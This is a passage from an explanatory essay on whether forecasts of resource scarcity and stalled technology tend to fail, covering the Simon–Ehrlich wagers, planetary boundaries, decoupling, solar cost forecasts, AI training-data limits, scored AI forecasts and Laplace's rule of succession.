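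The wager that Simon won in 1990 covered only metals with owners and prices. On 12 May 1995 he challenged environmentalists in the *San Francisco Chronicle* to bet on any trend in "material human welfare". Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied three days later, according to The Scientist's *Notebook*, and offered $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years. Econlib (2008) lists them all:

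- **Climate and air:** higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone near the ground, and more sulphur dioxide from Asia.
- **Food and land, per person:** less fertile cropland, less farm soil, less rice and wheat, a smaller ocean catch, and less firewood in developing countries.
- **Nature:** less virgin tropical forest and fewer species.
- **People:** more AIDS deaths, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

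Simon refused, comparing himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and whose opponents instead "want to bet on the conditions of the track". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the comparison in *Truth Serum*, a post on the blog Bet On It.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) found in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets over the ten years and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. With the most recent data they had, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three. AIDS deaths help explain the change, since they rose until about 2004, the year the bet would have ended, and have since fallen by about 70%.

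Simon had also named some measures he would have accepted, and the same study checked those.

| Ehrlich and Schneider's trend | Result by 2004 | Simon's alternative | Result by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean catch per person | Fell | Fish eaten per person, including farmed fish | Rose 7% |
| Rice and wheat per person | Fell by about 3% and 6% | Calories per person | Rose |
| AIDS deaths | Rose | Life expectancy | Rose from 66.1 to 68.7 years |

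The rice and wheat figures come from an Econlib reader who used United Nations data. Simon would have lost on only one of his own measures, skin cancer, whose age-adjusted rate had risen slightly by the time of the study.

Simon's objection is fair for several of the trends. People burn less firewood as they get richer, and farmers who double their yields need less cropland per person, so he would have expected to lose those bets even if he was right. Caplan makes this point, and adds that if Simon was right, both sides should have expected him to win the alternatives he proposed.

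The objection is much weaker for carbon dioxide, forests and species. Any harm from rising carbon dioxide or the loss of forests and species builds up slowly, so life expectancy in 2004 could not reflect how much damage was still to come. Simon had also claimed more than he would bet on. Schneider complained in 1996 that Simon had written of improvement in every measure of "material and environmental welfare" but would not bet on physical conditions such as the ozone layer. That year, in *Resources and Population*, Simon again claimed that almost every measure of both was improving, but he offered to bet only on material welfare.

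Desrochers and colleagues concluded that Simon's optimism was "once again largely validated", which is generous for a list on which he would have lost 11 bets and won one. Writing for AIER, a free-market research institute, Geloso argued that Simon had always said markets need good institutions, and blamed part of the rise in emissions on government fuel subsidies. He cites estimates that ending the subsidies would cut greenhouse gases by 5% to 36%. Even a 36% cut would leave most emissions in place, and people would still pay nothing for the damage those emissions do. A commenter on the Econlib post pointed out that nobody pays a price for pollution, wild fish or species.

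### From running out of inputs to running out of places for waste

Nordhaus noted in 1992 that the pessimists, who in the 1970s had feared that factories would stop for lack of oil, now feared the factories' pollution. He thought market failures could still limit growth in two ways. Under the "scale limit", people could produce more waste than the planet can tolerate, making cleanup extremely expensive. Under the "political limit", cleanup might be fairly cheap, but societies would lack the will or skill to do it.

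The cod collapse was mostly a political failure, since a lower catch limit in the 1980s would have cost far less than 32 years of closure. Governments stopped CFC producers as they were approaching a limit of scale. Climate change could involve both political failure and a limit of scale.

Putting a price on an externality is also hard because nobody can check it against a market, and Nordhaus's own estimates have changed a lot. In 1992 he thought a carbon tax of $5 to $10 per ton of carbon was the most that anyone could justify, and called the European proposal of about $100 "much worse than nothing". By 2017 he estimated the damage from emissions in 2015 at $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about $114 per ton of carbon. Inflation and the rise in damage over time account for some of the difference, but most of it comes from changes in his model and data. About 28% of the world's greenhouse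 gas emissions are now taxed or require a permit, mostly at prices below his later estimate.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström, a Swedish environmental scientist, and 28 colleagues tried to identify the scale limits. They listed nine processes that keep the planet stable and proposed safe boundaries for seven of them. The climate boundary is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. The concentration passed that level in the late 1980s and is now above 420.

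In 2023 an updated assessment put figures on all nine boundaries and found six crossed: climate, living nature, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic chemicals. The Planetary Health Check of September 2025, by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, added ocean acidification as a seventh. Only the ozone layer and the amount of dust and smoke in the air were still within their limits worldwide.

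In 2012 Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus (William's nephew) and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours technological solutions, argued that six of the nine boundaries have no worldwide tipping point. Clearing a forest in Brazil, for example, does not push a forest in Sweden closer to collapse. On their view, a single worldwide figure for land or fresh water is a poor guide to where the damage is, and any limit is a choice about which harms to accept. Defenders reply that a boundary marks the point where risk starts to grow, which need not be a tipping point. That is reasonable, but it makes a crossed boundary a weaker prediction than the word "boundary" suggests.

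The nitrogen boundary is 62 million tons of newly fixed nitrogen a year, and the 2023 assessment put actual use at about 190 million. Much of the excess runs into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae that use up the oxygen. But nitrogen fertiliser also feeds nearly half of humanity. Dieter Gerten and colleagues estimated in 2020 that current farming could feed only 3.4 billion people within four of the boundaries, including the one for nitrogen. With better-placed farmland, more careful use of water and fertiliser, less waste and less meat, the figure rose to 10.2 billion. The boundary is therefore conditional, like Malthus's ratios, because the number of people it allows depends on how they farm.

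### Are emissions and materials separating from growth?

Relative decoupling means that an economy's emissions or use of materials grow more slowly than its output. Absolute decoupling means that they fall while output grows, which a fixed limit on waste eventually requires.

Local pollution often falls as countries get richer, partly because people who breathe smoke can vote against it. In the 1992 discussion, Stavins reported that sanitation and drinking water improve steadily with income, while most air and water pollution rises at first and then falls. Carbon dioxide fits this pattern less well because it mostly harms people in other countries or in the future.

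Even so, some rich countries have cut their greenhouse gas emissions. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80%. Part of that fall came from importing goods it used to make, but emissions have fallen even when researchers count the carbon in imports. In 2023 Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found 11 rich countries whose economies grew while their emissions fell on that stricter measure between 2013 and 2019. They calculated that, at the same pace, those countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

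The world has achieved only relative decoupling. Since 1990, fossil carbon dioxide emissions have grown by about two-thirds while output has grown about 2.6-fold, so emissions per dollar have fallen by about 1.3% a year. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, emissions per dollar would have to fall by about 5.6% a year, four times as fast, to halve emissions in 25 years. Cheap solar power and electric cars make a faster fall more likely than it was, but continuing the past trend would not be enough.

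Materials are further behind. According to the United Nations, the world extracted about 30 billion tons of metals, minerals, fuels and crops in 1970 and more than 100 billion in 2024. Economic output grew about fivefold, so each dollar of output took less material, but most of the improvement came before 2000. The United States uses less of several metals than it did decades ago, which the economist Andrew McAfee takes as evidence that growth no longer requires more materials. In 2015, Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues found a much less encouraging trend when they included the raw materials extracted abroad to make rich countries' imports.

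Tonnage is a crude measure of harm, since a ton of gravel does far less damage than a ton of coal. Rising material use is therefore weaker evidence for the pessimists than rising emissions.

### The ingenuity gap

Simon assumed that scarcity prompts new ideas. The Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon accepted that it often does, but doubted that every society could supply enough of them. In *The Ingenuity Gap* (1995), he defines ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems, and distinguishes technical ingenuity, such as a new seed, from social ingenuity, such as a working court, market or research institute. Technical ingenuity depends on the social kind, because inventors need funding and farmers need credit to buy the seed.

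Scarcity increases the ingenuity a society needs, especially when the scarce thing is part of a living system. A country that loses its forests loses timber, but also soil, and silt then fills its reservoirs and smothers its reefs. Homer-Dixon lists four things that can hold back the supply of ideas at the same time:

- **Market failure:** prices leave out much of the cost of using a resource, and inventors can't capture all the benefit of their work.
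- **Social friction:** small, well-organised groups react to scarcity by protecting their own share, and block reforms that would help everyone.
- **Lack of capital:** around 1980, sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, compared with 2,900 in rich countries.
- **Limits of science:** research gets more expensive as it advances, takes decades to spread and suffers badly in political turmoil.

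Homer-Dixon expected decline and perhaps violence where the need grows faster than the supply. He thought future crises would be regional, with falling grain prices and surpluses in the West alongside conflict over scarce resources in parts of Africa and Asia.

He admits that he has no precise measure of ingenuity, which makes the theory hard to test, because anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that ingenuity ran short. He also mentions Machakos, a dry district of Kenya, where farmers reduced erosion as the population grew. Weak institutions are not the whole problem, since Canada had good scientists, a stable government and control of its waters when it lost its cod, though it was able to pay unemployment insurance to the people who had caught them.

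His regional argument has held up better. Chemists solved Crookes's nitrogen problem more than a century ago, but farmers in sub-Saharan Africa still use only about 20 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare, around a seventh of the world average, and their cereal yields are less than half the world average. Many of them live far from a port and have bad roads, pay much more for a bag of fertiliser than farmers in rich countries do, and can't borrow against the next harvest.

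## Forecasts that technology would stall, and how far the record generalises

Jevons considered every substitute for British coal he could think of and rejected them all. Crookes assessed the world's wheat land in much the same way. Optimists often generalise from such cases, arguing that forecasts that technology will stall are usually wrong because forecasters who can't name the next solution tend to assume there won't be one.

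The rule makes one claim about how forecasters reason and another about how likely their forecasts are to be right. The second matters more, because a forecaster can reason badly and still be right. The rule also covers much more than fuel and food, so it can be checked against forecasts about whole economies, solar panels and artificial intelligence (AI).

### The argument from knowledge

Simon's theory that shortages lead people to better methods is the economic version of the argument. The physicist David Deutsch gave a more general one in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and Crawford builds on it in Roots of Progress. It goes roughly like this:

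1. A material becomes a resource only when somebody knows how to use it. Iron ore was just rock until people learned to smelt it. Before people could make fire, Deutsch writes, some must have died of cold on top of the things they could have burned.
2. The supply of resources therefore depends on knowledge, which grows.
3. Nobody can list future discoveries, because anyone who could describe one in full would already have made it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this point in the 1950s.
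4. A forecast based only on known methods therefore leaves out the unknown ones, and these mostly help.

Deutsch remembers a colleague in the early 1970s who expected colour television to die out because the picture tubes needed europium, a rare metal, to make red. Manufacturers later replaced the tubes with flat screens that work differently.

New knowledge doesn't always help. Sonar made it easier to fish out the Newfoundland cod, and the invention of CFCs threatened the ozone layer. A bigger problem for the argument is that if nobody can describe a future discovery, nobody can say when it will come either, so Popper's point also counts against confident optimists. Deutsch accepts this, since he thinks that with the right knowledge people could solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, but not that they will always find that knowledge in time. We can learn how often they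 do only from the historical record.

### Hansen and the postwar boom

In December 1938 Alvin Hansen, a Harvard economist, used his presidential address to the American Economic Association to suggest that the American economy might have entered a lasting stagnation. After nine years of depression, nearly a fifth of workers were unemployed by the usual count. Hansen thought investment had depended on a growing population, new territory and new inventions. The frontier had closed, and the population was growing about half as fast as in the 1920s. Only invention remained, and he saw nothing coming on the scale of the railway or the car. He expected "sick recoveries which die in their infancy".

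The technologies behind some of the next big industries already existed by the end of 1938. The British engineer Frank Whittle had run a jet engine on a test bench in 1937, and DuPont had announced nylon in October 1938. The economic historian Alexander Field later estimated that American productivity grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of the century. Between 1948 and 1973, American output per person grew by about 2.5% a year and unemployment averaged less than 5%.

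Hansen's case is an imperfect test of the rule. Government spending on the war ended the Depression, and Hansen had called for more government spending. The population also grew by 28 million in the 1950s, compared with 9 million in the 1930s, because of a baby boom that demographers had not expected. Hansen was wrong about both inventions and births, and it is hard to say how much of the economic boom each explains. He also feared that too few people would be born, which was the opposite of Malthus's worry.

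### Solar costs

Solar power is a cleaner test because many forecasters estimated the same number for the same decade. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 forecasts of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. All came from the large models researchers use to plan climate policy.

| | Fall in cost per year | Cost after ten years (start = 100) |
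|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 2.6% | 77 |
| Every forecast was below | 6% | 54 |
| Actual | 15% | 20 |

None of the 2,905 forecasts predicted that solar power would get cheaper at even half the actual rate. Many of the models included a floor cost, a price below which solar power could not fall, and in several cases the actual price fell below it. The modellers couldn't see how panels would get cheaper than a certain point, so they assumed the panels wouldn't. *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), also finds that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for replacing fossil fuels.

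Forecasters can do better without naming any future invention. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond assumed that a technology's cost keeps falling at its past average rate, with random variation from year to year. If the yearly variation is *K* and there are *m* years of data, the typical error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, on a proportional scale, is about

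$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term under the root reflects future fluctuations, and the second reflects uncertainty about the true trend. In the 30 years to 2010, the cost of solar fell by roughly 10% a year, with a variation of about 15%. The formula then gives a middle forecast for 2020 of 37% of the 2010 cost, with a two-thirds chance that the cost would be between 21% and 64%. The actual figure was 20%, slightly below that range, so simple extrapolation would also have been too pessimistic, but by much less than the models.

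Way and colleagues tested a related method on the past records of more than 50 technologies. They found that continuing with fossil fuels would probably cost the world trillions of dollars more than switching quickly to clean energy. But in the same data, coal, oil and gas cost about as much today, after inflation, as they did more than a century ago, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The sample is also biased, because failed technologies rarely have long price records. The solar result is good evidence that people underestimate technologies that are already getting cheaper quickly, but much weaker evidence about problems for which no such technology exists.

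### Running out of text

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn mostly by predicting text, and developers have improved them by training larger models on more text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) forecast that developers would use up the world's high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and computer code, by 2026, with a middle estimate of 2024. They expected lower-quality text to last until between 2030 and 2040.

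In 2024 they revised the paper and moved the date for all public text to between 2026 and 2032, most likely 2028. They put the usable stock at about 400 trillion tokens. (A token is about 0.8 of an English word.) The largest training sets held around 10 trillion and were growing 2.4-fold each year, so the stock would last

$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 2.4} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

Doubling the stock would add less than ten months. This is Jevons's arithmetic for coal, with much faster growth.

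The first forecast changed because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than a hand-picked collection of books and papers. Text that Villalobos and colleagues had counted as low-grade became usable, just as poor copper ore becomes a reserve when someone works out how to treat it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the most quoted version of the warning at a conference in December 2024. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he called training data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that training on ever more of it would "unquestionably end". The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"* reports that he also spoke of "peak data". Like Crookes, he named what he thought would come next, AI agents and synthetic data (data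 that models generate themselves), rather than forecasting stagnation.

That is largely what happened. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* describes how many people in 2024 thought progress was slowing just as developers began to get results from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many times to solve a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A small number of problems can therefore produce a huge amount of training material. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, estimates that one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, turned tens of millions of tokens of human data into trillions, roughly a hundred-thousandfold increase. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that developers now train all major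 general-purpose models this way.

Scarcity also drew money into producing new data. According to the 2024 version of the Villalobos study, paying millions of people to write new text was unlikely to be economical (Fortune, 2024). Companies found that they could instead pay a few experts and generate much more data from their work. *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (姚, 2026), describes the American data supplier Snorkel AI, whose revenue grew 18-fold in a year. Its customers' specialists set the rules, and software then produces the data in bulk. For one New York cancer hospital, experts wrote eight rules for reading patient records and checked them against 3,200 records they had labelled by hand. The resulting model sorted one type of patient with 93% accuracy.

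Even so, the pessimists were partly right. Epoch AI thinks developers will probably use up public human text before 2030, although it doesn't expect them to run out of data altogether. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who points out that much of what researchers and engineers know has never been written down or depends on experiments nobody has run. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, says that hurrying the work would "just produce slop". But Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which he takes to show that far more efficient learning must be possible.

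Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report* that a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded in November 2026 that scaling was reaching its limits. That could be true of training on ever more text but not of AI as a whole, just as conventional oil output levelled off in the 2000s while shale kept total output growing.

### Scoring the AI forecasts

AI test scores kept rising quickly after the data warnings, and faster than almost anyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Others had accused Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, of believing the industry's hype, but his own forecasts were also too low.

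| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
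| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, who were asked about problems such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, on the equations that describe flowing fluids, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd writes that by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

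He explains two of his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether the faster pace would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. On most tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so scores rise slowly at first and then quickly through the middle range.

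Todd's results support a weaker claim than the general rule. Very few of the forecasters expected AI to stop improving, but they expected it to improve more slowly than it did. Most also correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on economic output and employment by now.

### When growth did slow

The economy as a whole has had at least one long productivity slowdown, which few people predicted. Output per hour in American business grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then by about 1.5% a year until 1995. It grew by about 3% a year for the next decade, as computers and the internet spread, and then slowed again. If the pace of 1947 to 1973 had continued, an hour of work in 2019 would have produced over 50% more than it did. According to the estimates Nordhaus reported, resource depletion explains only a small part of the 1970s slowdown.

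Some economists suspect that productivity statistics miss the benefits of free services such as internet search. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago calculated in 2017 that the productivity slowdown after 2004 was costing the United States nearly $3 trillion a year by 2015, several times most estimates of what those services are worth.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the fast growth between 1870 and 1970 was the exception. In that period Americans got electricity, running water, cars, telephones and antibiotics, and Gordon pointed out that a country can make such changes only once. Airliners, for example, have flown no faster since the first jets of 1958. His measure of technical progress, the growth in output that more education and machinery don't explain, averaged 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970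 and 0.4% from 2004 to 2014.

Gordon then reviewed the inventions that excited others, including robots, 3D printing, driverless cars and AI, and judged that none would make a large difference. Jevons had reasoned in the same way. Gordon forecast that output per person would grow by 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040. It has grown about twice as fast so far, though fifteen years remain. His account of the past does not depend on the forecast.

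Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gave a more worrying explanation in 2020, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They split growth into two parts:

growth in productivity = research productivity × number of researchers

American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by nearly half, so each researcher contributes about a fortieth as much growth as in the 1930s. Engineers kept doubling the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, as they had since the 1960s, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

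"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) implies that, for the whole economy, long-run productivity growth is about a third of the growth rate of research effort. Productivity would grow about 1.3% a year if research effort grew 4%, and about 0.3% if it grew 1%. This is a problem for Simon as well as for the neo-Malthusians. He was right that more people produce more ideas, but birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, and Jones later showed that in models of this kind living standards level off if the population shrinks. AI that can do research might change this, because companies can add computers much faster than countries can add scientists.

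### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Forecasters often promise too much, so a lack of imagination cannot be the whole explanation for their errors. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within twenty years. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it. But the lasers had drawn about a hundred times the energy the pellet released from the grid, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

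Nuclear planners made a similar mistake. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 large reactors by 2000, with a growing share of breeders, the type Nordhaus chose as his backstop. In 2000 the country had 104 reactors, none of them commercial breeders. France built a full-sized breeder, Superphénix, but it ran for only a small part of the time before the government closed it in the late 1990s.

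Breeder reactors were supposed to stretch scarce uranium. Mining companies then found plenty of it, fewer reactors needed it than expected, and the price fell by about three-quarters during the 1980s. The optimistic forecast for breeders failed partly because the pessimistic forecast for uranium was wrong. This probably happens often, since a backstop technology isn't needed if the shortage never comes.

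The best-known attempt at a broad forecast is a list in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000* (1967) of 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. They foresaw home computers and pocket phones, but also programmed dreams, human hibernation and artificial moons to light up large areas at night. In 2002 Richard Albright reported that a panel had judged fewer than half of the innovations to have arrived by 2000. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and under half in every other field.

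Albright thought that forecasts about computing did well because its costs had been falling steadily for years, a trend anyone could extrapolate. The evidence on solar power is consistent with this. A technology's own past seems to be a better guide to its future than a forecaster's general optimism or pessimism.

Some optimistic forecasts about AI have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of them by August 2026. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would soon replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

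*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many people thought wildly aggressive, did better. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Scores on one coding test were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 compared with a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. They also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that no company had yet done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If so, most of the next year's progress came from something other than larger training runs.

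### What a run of failed alarms can prove

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Crawford quotes, writes that when predicted shortages keep failing to arrive, either humanity keeps escaping by a miracle or the thinking is flawed. Those aren't the only two explanations, because the list of failed predictions isn't a fair sample.

People remember failed forecasts and sometimes invent them. There is no evidence that Charles Duell, who ran the US patent office in 1899, said that everything that can be invented has been invented, though the remark is often attributed to him. A few years later he predicted that the new century's inventions would make all the earlier ones look insignificant. Sceptics who turn out to be right are easily forgotten, because nothing happens to remind anyone of them. In the 1960s several economists correctly doubted that supersonic airliners would ever make money, but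 people rarely cite this as a lesson about forecasting.

How accurate AI forecasts look depends heavily on which ones are scored. Todd and AI Forecast Ledger cover the same years, but Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts from panels and surveys and found that they underestimated the speed of progress. The Ledger picks the loudest public claims, many from people who run AI companies, and found that they overestimated it. Both are probably right about the forecasts they chose.

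Deadlines also distort the sample. A forecast of disaster within ten years can be judged a decade later, while the 1972 forecast in *The Limits to Growth* runs to 2072. The forecasts that can already be judged therefore include a disproportionate share of rash ones.

The journalist Ed Conway avoided most of these problems, perhaps by accident. He planned a series of essays on materials that people had run out of, but gave up after one because he could hardly find any. Because he was looking for exhausted minerals rather than bad forecasts, his result didn't depend on which forecasts people remembered. Crawford adds a few species from long ago, such as silphium, a plant the Romans used for food and medicine and apparently consumed to extinction. Conway's search is strong evidence about minerals, but it isn't evidence about fish or the climate.

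The historical record is also biased because only survivors write it. The last written record of the Norse settlements in Greenland concerns a wedding in 1408, and nobody there recorded what went wrong afterwards. Archaeologists can recover cases like this one, as Kates did for the Maya lowlands. But if a disaster had ended civilisation everywhere, nobody would be around to count it, so survivors would see a record with no such disasters whether the risk was tiny or large. This bias matters for forecasts of global catastrophe but hardly for forecasts of copper or wheat shortages, which leave plenty of people to record them.

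Even a fair sample would have limits. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much a run of identical results can show. Suppose that some fixed share of alarms come true, and that before looking at any cases we think every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If *n* alarms in a row have failed, the chance that the next one comes true is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

and the chance that at least one of the next ten does is 10/(*n* + 11).

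| Failed alarms in a row | Chance the next comes true | Chance at least one of the next ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% |
| 10 | 8% | 48% |
| 20 | 5% | 32% |
| 50 | 2% | 16% |

After ten failed alarms it is reasonable to doubt the eleventh, but Laplace's rule still gives about an even chance that at least one of the next ten will be right. Hubbert's forecast for American oil was right for nearly half a century. If it counts as a success alongside the ten failures, the rule gives the next alarm a 15% chance of being right.

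How much the record changes someone's estimate also depends on their starting assumption. Someone who thought that only about one alarm in a hundred comes true would go from 1% to 0.9% after ten failures, while someone who had taken the alarms seriously would lower their estimate much more.

Laplace's rule also treats each alarm as an independent draw with the same odds, which favours the optimists. Many of the alarms failed for the same reasons, mainly cheap fossil fuel, fast-growing numbers of scientists and open trade. If ten failed alarms are really three independent cases, the chance that the next one comes true is 20%. If those causes weaken, as Bloom and his colleagues suggest for research, the past odds may not apply at all. Alarms about things nobody owns, like cod and the ozone layer, came true more often, so the failed alarms about metals are a poor guide to a warning about an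 aquifer.

A precaution can be justified even when the harm it guards against is unlikely. If a warning has an 8% chance of being right and a precaution would prevent all of the harm, it is worth spending up to 8% of what the harm would cost. This is a good argument for measuring an aquifer or funding research on a substitute, but a poor one for the compulsory sterilisations that some people defended with famine forecasts, because those did certain harm to prevent an unlikely one.
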